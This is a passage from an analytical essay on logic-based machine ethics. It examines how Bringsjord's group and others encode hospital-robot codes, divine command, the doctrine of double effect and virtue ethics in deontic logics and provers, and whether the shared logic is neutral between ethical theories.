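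This fits badly with the rest of the 2006 paper, in which human overseers select the code. The researchers remark in passing that the overseers will "(hopefully!)" have required O\* already. But if the overseers have chosen O\*, the search only checks their choice. If they haven't, the search needs a standard for choosing, and that standard comes from the labels, which the researchers wrote, rather than from the codes.

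This is easy to test. Leave the codes, the robots and the premise about duties as they are, and reverse the ranking of the outcomes:

| R1 | R2 | Original label | Reversed label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps life support on | Delivers medication | (+!!) | (−!!) |
| Keeps life support on | Delays medication | (−) | (−!) |
| Ends life support | Delivers medication | (−!) | (−) |
| Ends life support | Delays medication | (−!!) | (+!!) |

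When the same four queries are run again, R1 still ends the life support and R2 still delays the medication under J\*, but this combination now has the label (+!!), so the answer for J\* is yes. The answer is no for J, because R2 might deliver the medication, and for O and O\*, because R2 certainly delivers it. The search therefore picks J\*, and every step of the proof is as valid as before.

A sincere supporter of J\* might well reverse the labels, counting the five people who receive organs and perhaps whatever the hospital could do with the money it saves. The original comments on the outcomes mention only H1 and H2. Anyone who accepts the original ranking has therefore already rejected the reasoning behind J\*, and the search gives no independent reason to reject it.

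Bringsjord and colleagues are right that their symbols leave open how to measure outcomes, so the ranking could come from happiness, patients' rights or scripture. But someone must decide which outcome gets (+!!) before the search can begin. Also, not everyone would choose a code by its outcomes. A deontologist might reject J simply because it requires killing a patient.

The labels do not affect what the robots do once a code is in force. Without the four label formulas, O\* still proves that R1 keeps the life support on and that R2 delivers the medication. The claim that codes are exchangeable therefore does not depend on the ranking, which is needed only to choose O\* automatically.

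### The same example in another prover

In *Automated Reasoning in Deontic Logic*, Furbach, Schon and Stolzenburg (2014) later checked the example with a different program, the theorem prover Hyper. They used SDL instead of MADL because they considered the two not essentially different. They translated the SDL formulas into a description logic, a kind of logic designed for describing concepts and the relations between things, and then into Hyper's input format.

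The switch to SDL removed the operators for seeing to it that something happens. J now means that it ought to be that act(ag1, term), where ag1 is R1. The robot's name still appears in the formula but has no special meaning in SDL. Refraining from an action now just means not doing it. Furbach and colleagues also added that the label formulas hold in all ideal worlds, which are SDL's acceptable worlds. The prover needs this because the codes describe only what happens in those worlds.

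They then asked whether the following formula could be true:

N ∧ O\* ∧ P ¬(+!!)

N stands for the codes and the label formulas together, and P is SDL's permission operator, so P ¬(+!!) means that at least one ideal world lacks the best outcome. Under O\*, it ought to be that neither robot does its harmful action, so neither does so in that ideal world. The label formula then implies (+!!), which contradicts the assumption. Hyper found that the whole formula could not be true, and further tests confirmed that J, J\* and O do not guarantee the best outcome. The proof for O\* took Hyper 0.048 seconds, or about 2.6 seconds including the translation. Pellet, a reasoner for description logics, took about 2.5 seconds.

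The pattern of one yes and three noes therefore does not depend on MADL or Athena, but it still depends on the labels, which Furbach and colleagues took from the original. With the reversed labels, the same test would single out J\*.

Hyper's result is also weaker than the original one, because this version has no premise that robots fulfil their duties. The query establishes only that the best outcome ought to come to pass, although Furbach and colleagues describe it as a test of whether that outcome "will come to pass". It concerns ideal worlds, and the hospital may not be one. R1 could end H1's life support under O\* without contradicting any formula in their encoding.

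## What did it take to encode divine command, double effect and virtue?

Each hospital code contained one or two duties, and MADL already had symbols for everything in them. The Rensselaer group later encoded divine command, the doctrine of double effect and virtue, which are closer to the theories in ethics textbooks. These are a harder test of whether codes can be exchanged because they involve notions that MADL lacks, such as a command from God, a harm used as a means, or a person worth imitating.

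### Divine command

Bringsjord and Joshua Taylor wrote a chapter on divine-command ethics for the collection *Robot Ethics* (2012). According to a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the chapter presents a "divine-command computational logic" with a natural-deduction proof theory. The logic is meant "for the ethical control of a lethal robot" that acts on the divine commands it perceives. Bringsjord and Taylor therefore gave divine-command theory its own logic rather than simply adding its axioms to the hospital logic.

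The core of the theory is short. Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Ghosh (2018), in *Toward the Engineering of Virtuous Machines*, put it approximately as the view that actions are obligatory for humans if and only if God commands them. They cite the philosopher Philip Quinn's *Divine Commands and Moral Requirements* (1978) for a particular theory of this kind. In first-order notation, the core could look like this:

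∀x ∀α (Commands(God, x, α) ↔ Obligatory(x, α))

Suppose a military robot perceives a divine command to spare prisoners, and its software adds the formula Commands(God, robot, spare). The software then derives Obligatory(robot, spare) by modus ponens. Under this axiom an act is obligatory if and only if God commands it, so a general's order to spare prisoners obliges the robot only if God commands the same thing.

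Permission is harder to prove, because the robot must show that God has not commanded it to refrain from the action. It cannot prove this from a list of the commands it has perceived, since there may be others. Unless somebody adds an axiom that the list is complete, the robot can prove permission only for what God has commanded. Somebody also has to decide what counts as perceiving a divine command and whether commands addressed to humans apply to robots.

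In *Halakhic Responses to Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Machines* (2019), Rabbi Daniel Nevins asks whether Jews are liable when a machine does forbidden work for them on the Sabbath, and whether a robot could perform a mitzvah, a religious commandment. A committee on Jewish law approved his answers by 18 votes to none. In a footnote, he mentions Bringsjord and Taylor's chapter but says that "there is no religious reasoning evident" in it.

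Nevins doesn't develop the remark, and one could fairly reply that divine-command theory is a view about why acts are obligatory, which can be stated without interpreting any scripture. The formula above works equally well for Jewish, Christian or Muslim commands. But it therefore gives a robot no guidance until somebody has worked out what God commands. That work involves texts, precedents and sometimes a vote, and it happens before the prover starts, as did any reasoning behind the hospital code J.

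### The conditions of double effect

Roughly, the doctrine of double effect allows an action that does both good and harm if the agent does not intend the harm, does not use it to achieve the good, and does much more good than harm. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord expressed the doctrine in DCEC in 2017.

In their definition, Γ is the background knowledge, σ the situation, a the agent, α the action and t the time. In the event calculus, a "fluent" is a state that can begin and end, such as a person's being dead. A utility function μ gives each fluent a number at each moment, positive for good states and negative for bad ones. A good effect is the start of a good state or the end of a bad one, and a bad effect is the reverse. H is the horizon, the last moment considered.

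An action complies with the doctrine if it meets these conditions:

- F1: The action is not forbidden, so a has no obligation to refrain from it.
- F2: Γ ⊢ Σ_y (Σ_f μ(f, y) − Σ_g μ(g, y)) > γ, where y runs over the moments after t up to H, f over the states the action starts, and g over those it ends. In words, the net benefit exceeds some positive number γ.
- F3a: Γ ⊢ I(a, t, e) for at least one good effect e, so a provably intends some good. F2 must still hold when the good effects that a does not intend are left out.
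- F3b: Γ ⊬ I(a, t, e) for every bad effect e, so no proof exists that a intends any harm.
- F4: Γ ⊢ ¬▷(b, e) for every bad effect b and good effect e. The new operator ▷ means "is a means to", so the harm provably does not serve to bring about the good.
- F5: If there are bad effects, a would rather not be in a situation where it has to act.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord left F5 for future work because it requires reasoning about what the agent would prefer if things were different. Their formal doctrine therefore consists of F1 to F4.

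The printed formula for F1 does not match its explanation. It is

Γ ⊬ ¬O(a, t, σ, ¬happens(action(a, α), t))

which means that no proof exists that the action is *not* forbidden. Taken literally, it rejects actions that the axioms explicitly allow and accepts actions that they explicitly forbid. There are two ways to repair it. One is to delete the first ¬, so that an action passes unless the prover can show that it is forbidden. The other is to change ⊬ to ⊢, so that an action passes only if the prover can show that it is not forbidden. An action that the axioms do not mention, such as playing music to patients, would pass the first version and fail the second. Only the second is as cautious as the 2006 method.

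### Two trolleys

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord tested the definition on two versions of the trolley problem. In both, a runaway trolley is heading for two people, P1 and P2, who cannot get out of the way. In the first version, the agent can switch the trolley to a second track, where it will kill a third person, P3. In the second, there is no switch, but the agent can push P3 in front of the trolley, which kills P3 and stops it. The doctrine is supposed to allow the switch and rule out the push.

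The simulation used 39 formulas for the switch and 38 for the push. P1 and P2 stand at positions 4 and 5 on the first track. The trolley advances one position at each moment. The utility function assigns −1 to a person being dead and 0 to everything else, and γ is 0.5.

For the switch, the conditions work out as follows.

1. F1 holds, because nothing forbids switching the trolley.
2. F2 compares the deaths. If each counts once, P3's death contributes −1. The action also prevents two deaths, and subtracting −1 twice adds 2. The net benefit is 1, which is more than 0.5.
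3. F3a holds because the agent intends to save P1 and P2. This intention follows from an axiom that it ought to save both of them, through the DCEC rule that turns recognized duties into intentions.
4. F3b holds because the prover finds no intention that P3 die.
5. F4 holds because P3's death does not help to save anybody. The trolley would miss P1 and P2 even if the second track were empty.

The second step works only if preventing a death counts as ending one, since neither P1 nor P2 is dead yet. The third step requires the agent to intend to save both people. If it intended to save only P1, the intended benefit and the harm would each be 1, so the net benefit would be 0 and the action would fail.

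The push gives the same results for F1 to F3, because it also kills one person to save two. Only F4 is different. To find out whether a harm is a means to a benefit, the prover deletes every formula that mentions anything involved in the harm, and checks whether the benefit disappears. Without P3 nothing stops the trolley, and P1 and P2 die. P3's death is therefore a means of saving them, and the push fails. The prover needed 0.49 seconds to check F4 for the switch and 0.055 seconds for the push. (The printed definition of ▷ keeps exactly the formulas that the prover is supposed to delete, but the explanation beside it is clear.)

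Govindarajulu and Bringsjord acknowledge that the deletion test gives odd results when the harm and the benefit involve the same object. Suppose a hospital robot needs to give a patient an injection that will hurt her and cure her. Deleting every formula about the patient removes both the pain and the cure. The test would therefore count the pain as a means to the cure, though it is only a side effect, and the robot could not give the injection.

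Pushing P3 in front of a trolley passes F3b, one of the intention conditions, even though most people would say that whoever pushes P3 intends the trolley to hit P3. In the simulation, the agent's only relevant intention is to save P1 and P2, and no rule leads from intending an end to intending the means. This matters for a related principle, the philosopher Frances Kamm's doctrine of triple effect, which allows an agent to use harm as a means as long as the agent does not intend the harm. A robot could run under it by keeping F3b and dropping F4, but with these axioms that robot would push P3.

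### Which theory is double effect?

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord write that the doctrine of double effect "in a sense rises above philosophical debates" about which ethical theory is preferable. They cite experiments in which people's answers to trolley problems followed the doctrine whatever their ethical persuasions, which suggests that many people would accept the robot's verdicts in such cases. But the doctrine isn't independent of those theories, because its formal version borrows from two of them. F1 needs actions to be classified as forbidden, neutral or obligatory, as in deontology, and F2 needs numerical utilities, as in consequentialism. F3 adds intentions, which a simple utilitarian would ignore.

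Someone has to supply all these inputs. A pacifist would list more forbidden actions than a general, and a robot applying the same doctrine would then behave differently. If each death counts once, throwing the switch has a net benefit of 1, so raising γ from 0.5 to 1.5 would rule it out. F2 also depends on the horizon H, because it adds up utilities over every moment until then. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord describe a longer horizon as giving a stronger version of the doctrine, which is right for F3b and F4 because they then cover more effects. But a longer horizon makes F2 easier to satisfy in the trolley case, because a benefit of 1 at every moment adds up to 10 after ten moments.

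The doctrine also does not create duties. It determines whether the agent may switch the trolley, but the researchers wrote the duty to save P1 and P2 as an axiom for the simulation. They say they would ideally like the agent to derive it from more basic premises. Double effect is therefore only part of an ethical code, and a robot needs another source of obligations.

The doctrine of double effect is not quite an axiom either, because F3b requires that no proof of a certain formula exists, and this fact about the prover cannot simply be expressed as a formula in DCEC. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord therefore place the definition as a whole outside the language of DCEC, although its individual clauses use that language. Software outside the logic can check whether an action complies, but the agents in the logic may not know the answer. One robot cannot yet reason that another robot knows that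 a third robot's action complies. The researchers say that adding a symbol for the doctrine would be trivial, but that combining it with operators for knowledge and belief would not.

The same framework can also check systems that do not reason in logic, such as neural networks, but Govindarajulu and Bringsjord require access at every moment to what the system intends and what it is prohibited from doing. They consider a complete black box impossible to verify. Such a system could report its intentions in words, but the check would then depend on those reports being truthful.

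The two trolley runs test whether the definition distinguishes between cases as people do. They do not test exchanging one code for another, because only the facts change between runs. But the results imply that if the overseers deleted F1, F3 and F4, leaving only F2, the robot would approve the push as well as the switch, even though the facts of each case were unchanged. It would then be judging actions by net benefit alone. This exchange would require no new operators, since it only removes conditions.

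### Harm to oneself

A small change to the doctrine can require a larger one to the logic. Suppose the agent could stop the trolley by jumping in front of it. Many people would admire this sacrifice, but F4 forbids it because the agent's death would be the means of saving P1 and P2. The group therefore developed DDE\*, which allows an agent to use a harm as a means if it knows that the harm affects only itself.

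Govindarajulu and colleagues describe what this version needs in their 2019 paper on theorem proving. Besides making an exception for self-sacrifice, this version changes two of the conditions so that the agent must believe that the action is not forbidden and that its net benefit is large enough. DCEC already has an operator for belief, but a logic needs a separate way to express a belief about oneself as oneself, which philosophers call a *de se* belief. A robot may know that the jump will destroy the robot with serial number 7 without knowing that it is number 7.

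The researchers list *de se* beliefs among the requirements for the logic, but the small calculus for which they sketch a proof algorithm leaves them out. Moving from double effect to DDE\* requires a new kind of belief in the logic and a prover that can reason with it, even though the change looks like adding an exception to a rule when stated in English.

### Virtue and admiration

Virtue ethics was the group's most ambitious case, because it starts from people and their character, while the prover works with statements about actions. Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Rikhiya Ghosh published a first formalization, *One Formalization of Virtue Ethics via Learning*, in May 2018 and revised it for a conference in 2019. They do not recommend virtue ethics over other theories, but they suggest that virtuous robots might be easier for people to understand, since a virtue is stable over time and helps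 predict how someone who has it will behave.

Both versions rely on the philosopher Linda Zagzebski's exemplarist virtue theory. She compares moral words with words such as "water". People can use the word "water" correctly without knowing the chemistry of water, because they can point to samples of it. Similarly, they can learn what honesty is by pointing to honest people. They recognize such exemplars through admiration, then study them to identify their traits.

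The formalization turns this into a series of definitions. The first is admiration. Without its time indices, the revised version is roughly:

admires(a, b, α) ↔ Θ(a) ∧ B(a, a ≠ b ∧ happens(action(b, α)) ∧ ν(action(b, α)) > 0)

Agent a admires b's action α if a is pleased (written Θ) and believes that b is someone else, that b performed α, and that the action's total utility, ν, is positive. The researchers took the idea from a psychological model of emotions in which admiration is approval of someone else's praiseworthy action. They leave Θ undefined so that some agents can be pleased more easily than others.

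The learner then goes through these steps:

1. It identifies an agent as an exemplar once it has admired that agent's actions at least n times.
2. It observes the exemplar in different situations and looks for an action that recurs in them.
3. It generalizes from these situations to a trait, written ⟨σ, α⟩, which pairs a type of situation with a type of action.
4. It adopts the trait, so that it performs α whenever σ holds.

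For example, if an exemplar tells the truth when talking with Alice, with Bob and with Charlie, the learner concludes that it should tell the truth when talking with anyone.

### Why virtue needs a learning procedure

The third step infers a general trait from several observed cases. Unlike the deductive proofs discussed so far, it can lead from true premises to a false conclusion, since someone who is truthful with Alice, Bob and Charlie may still lie to Dana. Govindarajulu and colleagues add a new operator, Trait, and an inference rule that permits this step. They also had to extend ShadowProver to handle the rule.

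A generalization of some formulas is any set of formulas from which the originals all follow. The originals themselves qualify, since they follow from themselves, but the robot learns nothing new from them. A contradiction also qualifies, because everything follows from it. What the robot learns therefore depends on the method used to pick a generalization. The researchers propose anti-unification, which compares expressions and replaces the parts that differ with a variable. It turns hungry(jack) and hungry(jill) into hungry(x). A more powerful form can also replace predicates, so that "Jill likes Jack" and "Jill loves Jim" become "Jill stands in some relation to x".

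This makes the virtue code different in kind from O\* or the doctrine of double effect. The overseers write definitions and choose a learning method, but the robot learns its rules by observing people, so the rules depend on whom it has observed. Since the learned traits are formulas, the overseers could read them before the robot acts on them. But they could not approve the full code in advance, which the 2006 method intends them to do.

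Govindarajulu and colleagues tested the revised version in a simulated marketplace. One agent has a new item and an old item and describes both accurately when asked, while a second agent observes. The input states that the second agent regards the first as an exemplar, so the run does not show how admiration arises. The prover then derives a trait for the second agent, and that agent tells the truth about another item when asked. The whole process took 3.6 seconds. The May version contained a similar example, with broken and unbroken goods, but reported no run of the prover.

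The learned trait is narrower than honesty. In symbols it is

⟨B(d, t, holds(x, t) ∧ ν(utter(x), t) > 0), utter(x)⟩

which means that d states a fact x when d believes that x is true *and* that stating it has positive utility. If telling a buyer about a defect would do more harm than good overall, the trait does not apply. The May version had no such condition. Its trait was to state x whenever x holds, which is closer to strict honesty, although a robot that followed it literally would announce every fact it could put into words.

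### Utilities in a virtue code

The trait includes utilities because the definition of admiration included them from the beginning. ν uses the same kind of sum as condition F2 of double effect. In the May version, a state's overall utility is the sum of its utilities for each agent, which is Gips's weighted sum with every weight set to 1. A learner with these definitions admires actions that a utilitarian would call beneficial, then imitates the people who perform them.

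The May version also required that an admirable action have no bad effects, but the revision dropped this condition. A learner could then admire an action that harms one person and helps two, provided the total is positive. The push in the trolley problem is such an action, so the learner could come to admire someone who regularly does what the doctrine of double effect rules out.

Govindarajulu and colleagues reject an earlier formal account of virtue partly for a related reason. The philosopher Thomas Hurka defines virtue as loving good states of affairs and hating bad ones. They object that someone would have to show how this differs from consequentialism, which also starts from good and bad states. Their own version is open to the same objection. They can reply that their learner acquires habits instead of calculating the best action every time. But the values of states determine whose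 habits it acquires, and they acknowledge that the nature and source of the utility functions remain open questions.

An agent counts as virtuous, or "n-virtuous", if at least n agents regard it as an exemplar. A popular swindler would qualify if his admirers were mistaken about the effects of his actions. An "n-virtue" is supposed to be a trait that at least n virtuous agents have, but the printed formula omits the word "virtuous". Read literally, the formula makes any common habit, such as drinking coffee, a virtue.

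The 2006 method also requires a proof that an action is permitted, but the virtue definitions contain no operator for obligation and no symbol for permission. Under these definitions, a robot that has learned a trait simply acts when the relevant situation arises. Using this code in the 2006 framework would require an added principle connecting virtue to permission, such as that an action is permissible if it expresses a virtue. Virtue ethicists disagree about such principles, so adding one would mean choosing among versions of the theory.

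### What each code required

DCEC's designers expected to extend it. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord describe it as one member of a family of "easily extensible" calculi, in which a new operator is acceptable as long as it comes with suitable inference rules. ShadowProver also has a special language for adding such rules. The group could therefore keep most of DCEC and its prover when it moved from double effect to virtue, and this is real support for the idea of a common framework. The additions were still considerable:

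| Code | New axioms or definitions | New operators or logic | New inputs | New procedures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital codes | One or two duties each | None | None | None |
| Divine command | Obligatory if and only if God commands it | A divine-command logic with its own proof theory | Perceived commands | A way to recognize commands |
| Double effect | F1 to F4 | ▷, "is a means to" | Utilities, γ, a horizon, prohibitions, intentions | Deleting formulas to test for means |
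| Double effect with self-sacrifice (DDE\*) | An exception for harm to oneself, and conditions on beliefs | *De se* belief | What the agent believes about itself | None beyond double effect |
| Virtue | Admiration, exemplar, learning a trait | Trait, with its own inference rule | Utilities, Θ, observed behaviour | Generalizing from examples |

Only the exchanges among the hospital codes changed axioms alone. Within the other codes, overseers can replace one list of divine commands with another, raise γ, forbid more actions or require more admiration before an agent counts as an exemplar, all without changing the logic. These changes can seriously alter what a robot does, but they keep the same general theory.

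Each change of theory required new operators or procedures. The group also used different test cases for different theories, so the runs do not show one robot changing its behaviour because its theory changed. Such a comparison would be hard to make. In the trolley problem, for example, the virtue learner would have no applicable trait unless it had seen an exemplar in a similar situation, and the prover could derive neither that it should switch the trolley nor that it should leave it alone. The robot can reach a verdict there using the doctrine of double effect, because F1 to F4 apply to any action whose effects it can describe.

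The Confucian work that Bringsjord and Govindarajulu mentioned in Nallur and colleagues' 2023 paper was still exploratory, so it does not add another row to the table. It might need less new formal machinery than the earlier theories did. Govindarajulu and colleagues note that Confucian ethics also gives a central role to exemplary people, the *junzi*, so the existing definitions of exemplars and traits could be reused. A group that reused them would mainly change the axioms, because the operators and the learning method would already exist.

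## Is the shared logic neutral between ethical theories?

When overseers replace one ethical code with another but keep the logic, the logic's rules apply to the new code too. If one of those rules has ethical content, it applies to every installed theory, including those that conflict with it. Bringsjord and colleagues can therefore claim to be neutral between theories only if the shared rules are compatible with every theory.

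### Conflicting duties

SDL's axiom A3 rules out conflicting duties, so the logic is not neutral about whether moral dilemmas exist. Bringsjord and colleagues find the axiom "intuitively self-evident", but philosophers who believe in moral dilemmas think it is false. Jean-Paul Sartre described a student in occupied France who felt bound to stay with his mother and also bound to leave her and fight. Bernard Williams argued that someone who acts on one such duty may reasonably regret failing in the other, which suggests that the other duty was still in force. Philosophers who deny that dilemmas exist reply that people can regret a loss without having done wrong, and that only the weightier duty was ever binding. If the two weigh the same, they say, the duty is to fulfil one or the other.

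Suppose a ward has one ventilator and two patients who need it, and the robot's code says each of them ought to get it. If a and b mean that the first and the second patient get the ventilator, the code contains O a and O b, and SDL derives O(a ∧ b). If the ward merely happens to have only one ventilator, this is consistent, since the acceptable worlds may contain two, but the robot has a duty that nobody can fulfil. In MADL, the corresponding code contradicts the facts, because every agent has at least one ideal choice, and that choice would have to give the only ventilator to both patients. The 2006 paper requires robots to perform their obligations "subject to ties and conflicts among available actions", but an agent's obligations cannot conflict in the logic it uses for its example.

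Deleting A3 would not make SDL suitable for dilemmas. Suppose a code contains both O p and O ¬p, and let q be any statement at all:

1. p → (¬p → q) is a tautology.
2. O(p → (¬p → q)), because SDL makes every theorem obligatory.
3. O(¬p → q), from line 2 and O p, by A2.
4. O q, from line 3 and O ¬p, by A2.

A single conflict would therefore make everything obligatory, including killing the patients. To represent the student's situation, a designer must also weaken A2 or the rule used in line 2. Logicians have built systems that tolerate conflicts, but their weaker rules also apply to codes without conflicts.

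DCEC has a different problem, because its rules together imply that a robot performs every duty it recognizes. The lecture slides *Logicist Machine Ethics Can Save Us* (Bringsjord and Giancola, 2019) list fifteen rules, none of which resembles A3. Under one rule, an agent intends to fulfil a duty that it has and recognizes. Under another, an agent that intends an action perceives that the action happens, and under further rules, it knows what it perceives and what it knows is true. If the robot recognizes a duty to each patient, the prover can show that both get the ventilator, which contradicts the facts. DCEC can accommodate the dilemma only if the robot fails to recognize one of the duties.

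### Duties that arise after a wrong

In 1963 the philosopher Roderick Chisholm published a puzzle about what people ought to do once they have failed in a duty. Bringsjord and colleagues give a hospital version, in which s means that Jones performs lifesaving surgery and t means that he tells the patient he is going to do so:

1. O s: Jones ought to perform the surgery.
2. O(s → t): it ought to be that if he performs it, he tells the patient.
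3. ¬s → O ¬t: if he does not perform it, he ought not to tell the patient that he will.
4. ¬s: he does not perform it.

All four statements could easily be true of a real hospital. SDL derives a contradiction from them:

5. O s → O t, from 2 by A2.
6. O t, from 1 and 5.
7. O ¬t, from 3 and 4.
8. ¬O ¬t, from 6 by A3, which contradicts 7.

The translation may be causing the problem, because O covers the whole conditional in statement 2 but only its second half in statement 3. Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and Pasetto (2026), in *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic*, report the results for all four combinations. They used Isabelle, a program that checks proofs and can also search for proofs and countermodels.

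| Statement 2 | Statement 3 | Result in SDL |
|---|---|---|
| O(s → t) | ¬s → O ¬t | Contradiction |
| O(s → t) | O(¬s → ¬t) | Statement 3 follows from statement 1 |
| s → O t | ¬s → O ¬t | Statement 2 follows from statement 4 |
| s → O t | O(¬s → ¬t) | Both of these redundancies |

The redundancies show that the formulas have lost their meaning. In the second row, O s alone implies both O(¬s → ¬t) and O(¬s → t). The code would therefore require, just as firmly, that if Jones does not operate, he tells the patient he will.

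*Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre, 2019) shows the same pattern in an example based on the European Union's data-protection law. A company must process personal data lawfully, and it must erase data that it has processed unlawfully. An agreement with a customer may also oblige it to keep data that it has processed lawfully. The researchers wrote these duties in SDL and added that a company had unlawfully processed the data of a man called Peter. Isabelle proved that the company both ought and ought not to erase the data. From this contradiction it also proved an obligation to kill Mary, the other person in the example.

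The researchers then switched to system E, a logic by Lennart Åqvist in which O(t/s) means "t is obligatory, given s". System E orders possible worlds from better to worse, and O(t/s) is true if t holds in all the best of the worlds where s holds. In Jones's case, the best worlds are those where he operates and tells the patient. Among the worlds where he doesn't operate, those where he says nothing are better than those where he promises surgery. All four statements can then be true together. In the data-protection case, Isabelle found a model of the whole set of formulas and a countermodel to the obligation to kill Mary.

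System E still does not determine what the company should do now. It contains a duty to erase the data *given* that the processing was unlawful, and the fact that it was unlawful, but an unconditional duty to erase does not follow, because in the best worlds the company has processed the data lawfully and keeps it. A robot would need a further rule that it should act on the duties whose conditions match the facts.

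SDL's failure is a bigger problem for some theories than for others. Rule-based codes often specify what to do after a breach, such as apologizing, reporting it or paying compensation. An act utilitarian needs such duties less, because after a breach they can work out again which of the remaining actions is best.

DCEC also uses conditional obligations, but the fifteen rules include no counterpart of A2 for them, so Chisholm's derivation does not work in DCEC. However, the rules that lead from a recognized duty to an action apply to every agent, including humans. If Jones recognizes that he ought to operate, DCEC implies that he operates, which contradicts statement 4. Bringsjord and Giancola define weakness of will, in which an agent believes it ought to do one thing but does another because it wants to, yet their rules make this impossible if the agent really has the duty it believes it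 has.

### The value ranking in Horty's logic

System E orders worlds by how good they are, and Horty's logic goes further by attaching values to outcomes. Benzmüller and colleagues call the account of what an agent ought to do in Horty's logic "a utilitarian generalization" of SDL's acceptable worlds. This seems to be a problem for deontologists.

In the hospital example, the values might look like this:

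| | R2 delivers medication | R2 delays medication |
|---|---|---|
| R1 keeps life support on | 3 | 2 |
| R1 ends life support | 1 | 0 |

Horty finds R1's duty by comparing R1's options while holding R2's conduct fixed. Keeping the life support on is better whether R2 delivers the medication (3 versus 1) or delays it (2 versus 0), so R1 ought to keep it on. A utilitarian who counts the five people waiting for organs could choose numbers that reverse both comparisons and therefore R1's duty.

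A deontologist can choose numbers too. Suppose R1 has a duty not to end the life support and R2 has a duty not to delay the medication. If each outcome gets one point for every robot that does its duty, the four values are 2 and 1 in the top row and 1 and 0 in the bottom row. Each robot's dutiful choice now scores higher whatever the other robot does, so Horty's comparison produces exactly the duties the deontologist started with. The numbers only count the robots that comply, so the deontologist can use them without believing that an outcome worth 2 makes anyone happier.

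The robot's prover does not use the numbers, because Bringsjord and colleagues encode a logic's axioms and rules of inference, not its semantics. Van Berkel and Lyon showed how to turn the models of their value-free version into utilitarian ones without changing which formulas are valid. A deontologist can therefore use MADL without accepting that outcomes determine duties.

A deontologist using MADL cannot avoid its axiom that an agent can always fulfil all its duties. If a doctor has promised to be in two operating theatres at noon, some deontologists would say that she has two duties and will break one whatever she does. MADL cannot represent her situation that way, however someone assigns the values.

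### Good but not required

Classifying every action as obligatory, permissible or forbidden hides some morally important differences. Suppose one nurse stays four unpaid hours after her shift to sit with a frightened patient, and another walks to the canteen by the left-hand corridor instead of the right. Neither action is obligatory or forbidden. SDL can represent both only as P p ∧ P ¬p, which means that one may do the action or not.

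The first nurse's action is supererogatory. Bringsjord has proposed an extended hierarchy with two levels of such action above the obligatory. It also includes "suberogatory" actions, which are bad but not forbidden, such as being curt with a grieving relative. The Four Steps, as Nallur and colleagues describe them, require every theory to use the concept of supererogation.

Act utilitarianism may not meet the requirement. The group's formula for it makes an action obligatory if and only if it maximizes happiness. When one action is best, it is therefore obligatory and all the others fall short of duty, so none can be supererogatory. A utilitarian could meet the requirement by adding an axiom that no action is supererogatory, just as an atheist can use the word "God" to deny that God exists. But if a "genuine, robust" theory has to recognize some supererogatory actions, the requirement excludes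 act utilitarianism, which is one of the group's examples.

A richer vocabulary also does not make a robot do more than its duty, because neither of the 2006 method's two conditions gives it a reason to stay with the frightened patient. Somebody would have to add a rule about when it should go beyond its duty and how much of its other work it should give up to do so, and ethical theories disagree about that as well.

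### Must ethics consist of statements?

Every logic discussed so far needs statements to reason from, and in the paper by Nallur and colleagues, Bringsjord and Govindarajulu accept only declarative theories as credible. Moral particularists think that good moral judgement does not depend on general principles. Jonathan Dancy, the best-known of them, argues that a feature can count in favour of an action in one case and not in another. Having borrowed a book from someone is normally a reason to return it to them, but it may be no reason at all if you discover that they stole it from the library. A particularist therefore expects any axiom like "whoever has borrowed something ought to return it" to fail in some cases.

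Defenders of logic can answer that exceptions are statements too. System E can contain both O(return/borrowed) and O(¬return/borrowed ∧ stolen) without contradiction, because the best worlds in which someone has borrowed a book need not be ones in which the lender stole it. Benzmüller and colleagues mention support for duties with exceptions as a notable feature of Åqvist's logic. This works well for exceptions that somebody has thought of, but particularists claim that no finite list covers them all.

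A second reply is that particular verdicts are also statements, so an engineer could fill Φ(C) with thousands of judgements about single cases and no general rule. But a hospital robot will keep meeting cases that differ from all of them. Without a principle connecting the old cases to a new one, the robot can prove nothing about the new one, and the 2006 method then requires it to stop and ask its overseers. A particularist might accept that robot, but the hospital would have to employ someone to decide the new cases.

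Bringsjord and Govindarajulu agree that circumstances matter. They say that applying even a simple principle, such as one against premeditated murder, means taking account of local facts that are not in any data about the past, and that these facts must be expressible as statements. Their disagreement with the particularists is over this last requirement. An experienced nurse may see that a patient is not ready for bad news without being able to say what she noticed. The logicist only faces a lot of work if she could always spell it out given enough time; otherwise, part of ethics stays outside the robot's axioms.

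Aristotle called this kind of judgement *phronesis*, or practical wisdom. In his talk abstract *Can Phronetic Robots be Engineered by Computational Logicians?*, Bringsjord describes it informally as wise practical reasoning that is holistic, affective, balanced and creative. He says engineers need a formal description, so he begins to formalize it by drawing on Aristotle, Kant and his own account inspired by Leibniz. He answers no to the title's question, but adds that a "zombie" phronetic robot is possible and that his lab has videos of one.

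In philosophy, a zombie is a being that behaves like a conscious person but has no inner experience. A hospital that cares only about conduct could accept a zombie robot if it behaved wisely in new situations. Many virtue ethicists could not accept one, because they think a virtuous person also has the right feelings. In his answer, Bringsjord therefore concedes that a robot can only imitate part of one major theory. The abstract contains no formulas or test results, so it offers little evidence that the imitation would extend to cases the robot's designers did not foresee.

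### Making the logic exchangeable too

If no single logic suits every theory, overseers could exchange the logic along with the code. This is the idea behind LogiKEy, a framework that Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre designed for experimenting with ethical and legal theories. It uses classical higher-order logic (HOL), in which formulas can refer to properties and functions as well as to individual things. In HOL, a statement that may be true in some worlds and false in others becomes a property of worlds. SDL's operator then needs only a definition:

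O φ is true at world w if and only if φ is true at every world v that is acceptable from w.

A2 and the rule that theorems are obligatory follow from this definition. A3 also needs the assumption that at least one world is acceptable from each world, which takes one more line. To replace SDL with system E, a designer imports a different file of about thirty lines. Isabelle's proof search and countermodel search work for both, so the researchers could run the data-protection case under each logic and compare the results.

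LogiKEy also covers a conditional logic by José Carmo and Andrew Jones, and its developers have experimented with input/output logic, which uses explicit rules instead of possible worlds. The largest ethical example in the 2019 paper is Alan Gewirth's argument that anyone who acts for a purpose must grant all such agents a right to freedom and well-being. To formalize it, David Fuenmayor and Benzmüller had to combine Carmo and Jones's logic with a logic of context, because the argument relies on what "I" means from each agent's point of view. The provers helped them find and repair some minor flaws in Gewirth's reasoning. The researchers chose this combined logic to fit one theory, whereas the 2006 hospital example expresses all four of its codes in a single logic.

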